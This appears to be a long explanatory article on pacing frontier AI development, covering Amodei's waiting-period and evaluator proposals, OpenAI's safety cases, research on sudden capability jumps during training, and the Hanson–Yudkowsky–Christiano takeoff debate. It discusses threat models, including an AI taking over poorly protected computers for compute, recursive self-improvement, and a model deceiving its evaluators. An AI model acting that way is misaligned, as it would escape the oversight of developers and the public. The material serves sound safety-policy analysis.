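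He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* (2026), he would spend the extra time on company operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He preferred to tie a model's progress to evidence of its safety. He also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, but thought developers might get around those limits more easily.

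### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible American law for companies that build the most capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe its five principles in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators alone.
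2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They could come from the government or from licensed private organisations, on the model of bank supervision.
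4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Work on alignment, security and safety would probably be exempt.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It would block models that were too capable for their safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

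Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a regulator modelled on the one for aviation, with the power to block or reverse releases. The November version extends that power to training and internal use, closing the gap left by rules that cover only release.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. A single METR evaluation can take all 14 days, which leaves little time to act on the result.

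Suppose a developer produces a new model every 120 days, and the law requires a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range. If no work on the next model can begin without the latest one's help, the cycle becomes 120 + 75 = 195 days, and the developer produces about 1.9 models a year instead of 3. But this holds only if the latest model's help is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date.

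In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait. Let T be the normal cycle, w the wait, and s the factor by which the new model speeds up the work compared with the previous one. During the wait the team completes only w/s days' worth of work at the new speed, which leaves T − w/s days to go. The whole cycle therefore takes:

w + T − w/s = T + w(1 − 1/s)

| Speed of work with the new model, compared with the previous one | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 75-day wait |
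|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 121 days | 127 days |
| 1.25 times | 123 days | 135 days |
| 2 times | 127 days | 158 days |
| 5 times | 131 days | 180 days |
| No progress without the new model | 134 days | 195 days |

METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast roughly shows where companies are in this table. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's own use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. At that factor, a 75-day wait adds about 30 days of delay. One new model presumably adds only part of that speed-up over its predecessor, so the real delay today would probably be shorter, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by less than a week.

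The delay grows as AI does more of the research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. If AI could eventually do all the work in a few days, but each model was essential for building the next, a 75-day wait would still allow no more than about five generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26. The limit would fail if an older model whose wait had ended could build a successor by itself in less than 75 days. A regulator would then need to restrict older models too.

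The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, is alignment work that also makes the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei mentions no outside check on the 14 days and no published log of who used the model for what. An embedded evaluator could in principle provide both.

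### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different check, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

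A capability threshold usually lets training continue until a test gives cause for concern. If the developer must instead make a safety case before continuing, training stops unless there is good enough evidence that it is safe to proceed. This is useful when tests can't measure exactly how capable a model is, because uncertainty then counts against continuing. The developer would also have to renew the case during the run, since evidence about one checkpoint gradually becomes out of date as the model improves.

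But somebody still has to decide how good the evidence must be. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted whether the plan would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried out "the real versions of all of this".

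### The thresholds come back

Amodei's fifth principle would require an agency to decide how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, which is the problem that pacing was supposed to avoid. Amodei doesn't specify any thresholds, but suggests that CAISI, the AI safety body at the American standards agency NIST, could set them. Having someone other than the developer decide would be an improvement, but CAISI would face the same wide margins of error in tests.

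OpenAI's policy proposals are similarly vague on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the framework OpenAI published in June and found that OpenAI had specified the limits on state law far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, but gave no number for them either.

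Pachocki has come closest to giving one. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He has not proposed this range as a limit. Davidmanheim points out that perplexity per token is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 1.0 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, so the second seems to have passed the whole range although it is no better. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for differences in the companies' data.

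Amodei would rather block individual models than cap compute. A cap would be easier to measure but would become less restrictive as methods improved. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi thinks such improvements account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

The waiting period also requires a measure of capability, because it applies only to a "significantly more capable" model. Suppose this meant a model with at least twice the time horizon of the previous one. A developer that raised the horizon by 50 per cent each time would never have to wait, even though two such steps more than double it. As with staged releases, a fixed point of comparison would solve this problem. Each new model would be compared with the last one that went through a waiting period. Small differences between models would still be hard to measure.

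A simpler rule would keep every new model from helping with research until it was at least 75 days old, whatever its ability. Nobody would have to measure the size of the improvement. On METR's graph of Anthropic's models, where the trend is 29 points a year, the models helping with research would trail the newest model by about six points. However, the rule would also delay harmless updates.

### Enforcement and capture

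Critics of the November essay disagree about whether its proposals are too weak or too strict. Mowshowitz supports most of them but doubts that the rules would constrain companies much. He expects companies to find risk reports easy to game, and says Anthropic has already written one safety document for California law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The major companies already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also reports that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

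The power to block a model is the essay's main answer to the first two complaints. In October, however, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a much narrower power. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, while Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic said after the leak that it would update that part. The November essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so it is hard to tell how much of the stronger version the company will push for.

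Others fear the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. The defined administrative process and the licensed outside testers would somewhat limit an official's discretion, but one agency could still make a bad decision for the whole industry.

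How much these rules would favor large companies depends heavily on which companies the law covers. Waiting periods and evaluators cost a rich company a small share of its money and a newcomer a large one. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, published the charge that the company's sample legislation sets the frontier threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. That threshold is only twice the estimated training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If the charge is accurate, the law would cover many companies well behind the leaders. A higher threshold would largely meet the objection, though it would need regular revision as methods improved.

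Hot Air also argues that American rules can't slow the frontier while Chinese companies ignore them. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a wait added the full 75 days to every cycle and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the lead would last between two and five cycles. With a 15-day delay, it would last between 12 and 24. The speed limit would therefore reduce the lead fairly slowly now, but much faster as AI took over most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants the limit. He would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centres. Political support is also uncertain. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times*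 attacked the plan.

People who want a ban, such as the supporters of the superintelligence bill, think pacing is far too weak. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. RogerDearnaley, commenting on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, makes a simple version of the first argument. If a careful company has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome and its rivals only 60 per cent, it makes things worse by stopping alone. This argument doesn't apply to a pause that everyone joins, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

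Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time. To keep that promise, Anthropic would need to know what evidence should make it stop, and Amodei's proposals for a slower pace don't specify that evidence.

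## Do capabilities jump within a training run?

Safety buffers, staged checkpoints and waiting periods give a developer time to react only if a model's ability changes little between tests. If a dangerous ability could appear in full between two consecutive checkpoints, a harmless result on the first would be almost no evidence that the second was safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, treats this as a real possibility and concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

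### The claim of emergent abilities

The dispute goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected dozens of examples. On its graphs, scores stay near chance over a wide range of training compute, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers below 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² training operations), and managed four and five digits only at 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³).

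Developers can misjudge why a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same basic design and about eight times the training compute.

These graphs compare finished models of different sizes, with large gaps in training compute between them. Training compute grew thirteenfold between the two GPT-3 models above, so a gain that looks sudden on a graph may have been gradual in between. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have run one or two tests inside that gap. Wei and colleagues also warned that better data can make an ability appear with less compute. A developer therefore can't rely on an earlier model to decide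 when to test.

### How a metric can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly. If the test gives credit only when all k tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then:

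accuracy on one token: p = exp(−loss)

chance of a fully correct answer: p^k = exp(−k · loss)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy on each token | All 20 tokens right | At least one full success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Over the whole table, accuracy on each token rises by less than half, while the share of fully correct answers rises about a thousandfold. Each time the loss halves, the success rate rises to its square root, going from 1.2 per cent to 11, then 33, then 57. Someone who looked only at full answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden gain, although the model had improved steadily.

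Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent. If a model's errors cluster in a few answers, it gets more answers fully right than the formula predicts. But the formula produces curves much like the published ones. The researchers tested it on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored whole answers, the larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers.

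They then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the claims used one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

Finer scoring can give a developer earlier warning without more frequent tests. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, a test of 100 questions has a 31 per cent chance of showing no successes. A record of accuracy on each step would show the model's progress long before that. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues similarly found that the loss improved in models whose scores were still close to chance, although the loss didn't predict when the scores would rise.

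### When every step has to succeed

A harsh metric may still be the right one. If a procedure for making a weapon has 20 steps and fails when any of them fails, the person attempting it cares about the full success rate, which is the column that jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make this point about practical and policy questions in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. The metric would then help explain past jumps but be much less useful for predicting new ones.

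How much this matters depends on whether someone can correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. A person who can't check his work until the end needs 87 attempts at the whole procedure, on average, to complete it once. If he can check each step and repeat it when it fails, he needs an average of only 25 steps in total. The danger then grows gradually with the model's accuracy, and an ability that looks negligible on a test that counts only complete successes could already be useful to him. A developer should therefore work out which kind of procedure a threat involves before choosing the metric.

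Gentler metrics don't remove every sharp change. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on eight of twelve tests improved from the beginning of training. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

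For the examination questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability that the model gave to the right option, a continuous metric, and found the same threshold. A third metric, the Brier score, had been improving earlier. It measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better, but the researchers warn that a better score doesn't always mean a better model. For example, a model that guesses among four options with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25 per cent instead, the score falls to 0.75, though the model is no better at picking the right answer. A metric can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement in the ability that matters.

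After the threshold, scores in this experiment climbed gradually. Du and colleagues tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, often enough to catch the climb after it started. A developer in the same position would have had no warning before the climb began, but would have had some time before the ability became strong.

A jump can also come from the choice of questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that mixing easy and hard questions can create a threshold in the average that appears in neither group. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump still appears when researchers change the metric, questions and prompt, and if they can find a mechanism for it inside the model.

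### Sudden changes inside the network

The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in 34 models. A language model has many attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use for a prediction. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. After "Mr Dursley" has appeared once in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". This helps the model learn from its context (the text it has been given) without changing its parameters.

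Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve, and the researchers saw no similar bump later in training.

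There is also evidence that induction heads caused the jump in learning from context. Models with a single layer can't form these heads and didn't show the jump, but they did show it after a small design change that made the heads possible. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 checkpoints per model.

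The whole change took 2.5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training. For a given model, going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doubles the compute, so testing at every fourfold increase in compute could easily miss the change. The interval between Du and colleagues' checkpoints was 17 times as long as the change. An induction head is not dangerous, but Olsson and colleagues raise the worry that a dangerous behaviour could form just as abruptly.

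Later research partly explains the suddenness. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found three smaller circuits that interact to produce the head. As in the 20-token calculation, progress on one part does little until the others work too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found in a simplified model that the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length. If large models behave the same way, doubling the context length would delay the head fourfold, and a test scheduled from an earlier run with the shorter context would come too early.

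*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of neighbouring checkpoints. It uses Pythia, a set of small open models trained for 143,000 steps each, with a checkpoint saved at least every 1,000 steps, or less than 1 per cent of the run. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very small until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next, so even 143 evenly spaced tests would not have caught the ability partly developed.

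The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. The method can't provide an early warning because it requires the later checkpoint. Each task in the experiment was also a single question, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters, slightly more than the second-smallest GPT-2. The experiment shows that narrow skills can appear between close checkpoints, but it provides little evidence about something as broad as planning a cyberattack.

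### Progress before the visible jump

Grokking is a more extreme case. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a small network can memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that this delay can last up to hundreds of thousands of steps. A developer that saw a flat score for that long could reasonably think the model had stopped learning.

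But the network does change during the wait. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that hidden measures of its progress rise before its visible performance jumps. Here the ability builds continuously, and only the test result is sudden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise notes that a capability can emerge suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually.

A developer could in principle get earlier warning of a jump by testing for the mechanism behind a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, but it would need to know what to look for. Researchers can recognise the mechanism behind a simple arithmetic task because they understand the task completely. Nobody knows what the mechanism for deceiving an evaluator would look like before a model has one.

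Grokking is also less likely in ordinary pretraining. It happens after a network has overfitted its training data, and Du and colleagues point out that large language models usually underfit theirs. They add that a model may still fit some patterns in the data, such as addition, well before it fits the rest.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found a related warning sign in a model that predicts text one character at a time. Shortly before a sudden improvement, the model made more errors than it had in the previous 100 passes through its data. A stalled or falling score is therefore a weak reason to test less often, and may even be a reason to test more often.

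### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Sudden changes in single skills are compatible with a smooth loss curve, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to:

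k^(−(α+1))

If a prediction has an average loss of b before the model learns the relevant skill and a afterwards, a model with the first n skills has an average loss of about:

L(n) = a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

Here ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. The formula is a smooth power law in n, although each skill arrives all at once. The steps disappear from the average because there are many of them and the later ones are tiny.

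Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, each a different puzzle about whether three digits in a string of ones and zeros add up to an even number. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common made up about one in 1,800. The network's loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. If a dangerous skill were as rare as the hundredth subtask, learning it would lower the average loss by only 1/1,800 of the difference between b and a, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

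The pattern is less clear in real language. Across Pythia models of different sizes, some individual predictions improved sharply at one size, as if they depended on a single skill, but most improved at several sizes, as if they depended on many. This suggests how both sides of the dispute can be right. A narrow ability that depends on one skill can jump, while a broad one that depends on hundreds improves gradually because the model learns those skills at different times.

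The model also gives a rough idea of how much can change between tests, because it predicts that the number of skills grows with the number of training steps S as S^(1/(α+1)). For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083, so four times as much training brings about 3.6 times as many skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that this model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes an alternative in which the number of skills grows in direct proportion to training time. Under either model, if training increases fourfold between two tests, about three quarters of the skills present at the second test would be new. Most of those skills are harmless, but a developer that tests for only a few dangerous ones needs to have picked the right ones.

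*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) has since found many separate jumps directly in language models, concealed by a smooth average loss curve. It found them by splitting the change in loss according to the direction in which training had moved the parameters. A developer can apply a simpler version of this method by recording the loss on particular kinds of text, such as laboratory protocols or exploit code, instead of one figure for everything.

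### Predicting an ability before it appears

A sudden change would be much easier to manage if a developer knew roughly when it was coming. Du and colleagues' threshold offers one way to predict this. In their experiment, models with the same training loss had the same scores, regardless of size or training time. A developer that found the threshold on one model could therefore schedule the next model's tests by loss instead of by date, testing most often near the threshold. But this works only for an ability that some model already has, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and how they split text into tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the same link between loss and ability in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and stress that it holds only when the training data stay fixed. Companies change their data with almost every model.

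Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a model will first succeed at a task, using models that can't yet do it at all. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned checkpoints began to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in training, than checkpoints given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples moved this point earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no examples to estimate the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should first succeed. They then checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

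| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (examination questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These distances are useful, but all are shorter than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase in compute could miss the warning for three of the four tasks (only narrowly for the mathematical problems), because the ability could appear before the next test. Snell and colleagues also counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. By Kaplan's relation between loss and compute, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 2.7 times as much compute, so a "correct" prediction could still be wrong by more than the margin the buffer left.

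Nobody has tested the method on harder abilities. Snell and colleagues used it to predict that models trained like Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, too few to test the prediction.

If fine-tuning brings out an ability earlier, as their experiment suggests, then anyone who can fine-tune a model can get a dangerous ability from it before the unmodified version shows it. A developer therefore learns more by fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it than by seeing an unmodified checkpoint fail. The results give an estimate of what a determined misuser could do now and an early sign of what the next models will do without fine-tuning.

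Forecasts are less reliable over a wider range of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that gave the models a different number of answer choices.

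A developer can't assume that a dangerous ability will be among the predictable 39 per cent, so it can check how accurate its forecasts of harmless abilities have been and widen the safety buffer if they have been poor. Lourie, Hu and Cho used models far smaller than today's, and they expect that better methods could make forecasts more reliable.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Two training runs with identical data and settings can give different results, because each starts from random parameters and uses its data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in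 between. A graph with one run per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, so harsh scoring doesn't explain them. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even though each model either had the skill or didn't.

They found the same pattern in larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last layers to random values, using 80 different seeds, and retrained the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored roughly at chance or better. However, the failing models differed mostly in not having learned to answer in the required format, so the split is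 weaker evidence of a jump in knowledge than it appears.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that chance affected the timing. They compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

These results make it risky to base a test schedule on an earlier run, even one of the same size. They also limit what a developer can learn from small trial runs. If ten trial runs all lack an ability, the chance that the next one has it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. But a single success among the ten would be a useful warning, because larger runs tend to succeed more often. At full scale a developer can usually afford only one run, so it has to test that run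 as if it might gain the ability early.

### Reinforcement learning

Almost all of these experiments concern pretraining, while many of the recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. In 2025, researchers reported that scores in reinforcement learning rise and then level off towards a ceiling. If this pattern holds, a developer can eventually tell that more training will add little, but not early in the run.

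Take a simple saturating curve, where C is the compute used, A is the ceiling and M is the compute at which the score reaches half the ceiling:

score = A / (1 + M/C)

Suppose one run has a maximum score of 40 per cent and reaches half of it at 400 units of compute, while another has a maximum of 80 per cent and reaches half of it at 800 units. After 40 units, both score just under 4 per cent, and few tests could detect the difference. After 1,600 units, the first scores 32 per cent and the second scores 53 per cent. A developer using the curve to decide when to stop therefore needs tests well into the run, including some near the point where the score reaches half its maximum.

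Reinforcement learning could also cause a capability to start improving suddenly. Suppose the checker rewards only fully correct answers and the model makes 16 attempts at each task. If the answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it has about a 1 per cent chance of earning any reward on a task. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, the chance is 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 87 per cent. Modest progress in pretraining can therefore give the model frequent rewards to learn from on a task where it would otherwise have earned almost none.

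Before reinforcement learning starts, a developer can check whether it might cause a jump in capability by letting the model try each dangerous task many times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that current models often produce at least one correct answer to a complex problem if given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning could make those rare successes common, so a test with only one attempt per task may badly understate what the model can do after further training.

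A score that has levelled off may also rise again. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that shift during reinforcement learning from carrying out procedures to planning strategy. If a model goes through stages like these, its score may level off when it has mastered the procedures and rise again once it starts to plan. The ceiling of a fitted curve then applies only to the current stage, so a developer should keep testing after the scores flatten.

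The sharpest gains may come when a developer changes its methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that progress often looks continuous on averaged benchmarks, but that new tools or new kinds of later training might bring larger jumps. A developer decides when to adopt such a method internally, so it can test the model just before the change and again before anyone uses the improved version.

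## Do capabilities, or their effects, jump from one model to the next?

Successive models usually differ in size, data, training methods and tools, so ability could jump between two finished models even if it rose smoothly within each training run. Experience with one model would then be a poor guide to the next. Researchers began arguing about such jumps long before they had capable models to test. They called the subject takeoff, meaning the change from AI with a small influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one.

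### A few large insights or thousands of small ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson understood Yudkowsky to believe that a single AI could, within a few weeks, go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a week is a long time for a computer, enough for about 10¹⁵ sequential operations.

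Hanson thought this would require unusually lumpy progress, whereas most tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users gradually collects. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each generation of tools to build a better one, but his team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times better (2²⁰), but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of such a series of insights in AI research.

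Yudkowsky thought a jump could happen in several ways. AI might gain a missing ability like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, a possibility he and Soares later repeated. An AI might also suddenly get far more computing power by renting it or by taking over badly protected computers. Suppose an AI would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. If ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, it would still finish in five years.

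His most important route was recursive self-improvement. He argued that a loop in which AI improves AI should either peter out or explode, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce gentle growth. A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let y be ability, set to 1 today, and let m be its present growth rate:

dy/dt = m · y^a

If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is less than 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is more than 1, ability would become infinite after a time of 1/(m(a − 1)) if physical limits didn't stop it first.

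Yudkowsky's argument is right that steady exponential growth needs *a* to be exactly 1. But if *a* is close to 1, growth stays nearly exponential for a long time. If ability now doubles every four months and *a* is 1.1, the explosion comes after almost five years. If *a* is 2, it comes after about six months. Nobody knows the value of *a*, and it need not stay constant. Hanson objected that dozens of factors normally grow together and speed one another up, yet total growth is usually still exponential. To break that pattern, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down.

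A decade later Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as new evidence, because the program discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson answered that one big advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Citations follow almost the same distribution in most research fields once they are divided by the field's average, so if AI were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share. Hanson later added that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, in which case the test would show the same pattern however lumpy the field was.

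### A slightly worse version comes first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI would transform the world before anyone built the kind of system Yudkowsky feared. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. If a company can raise enough money to build an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build one that merely transformed it, and profited enormously in the meantime.

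Christiano called this view slow takeoff and proposed testing it by whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff as about one in three.

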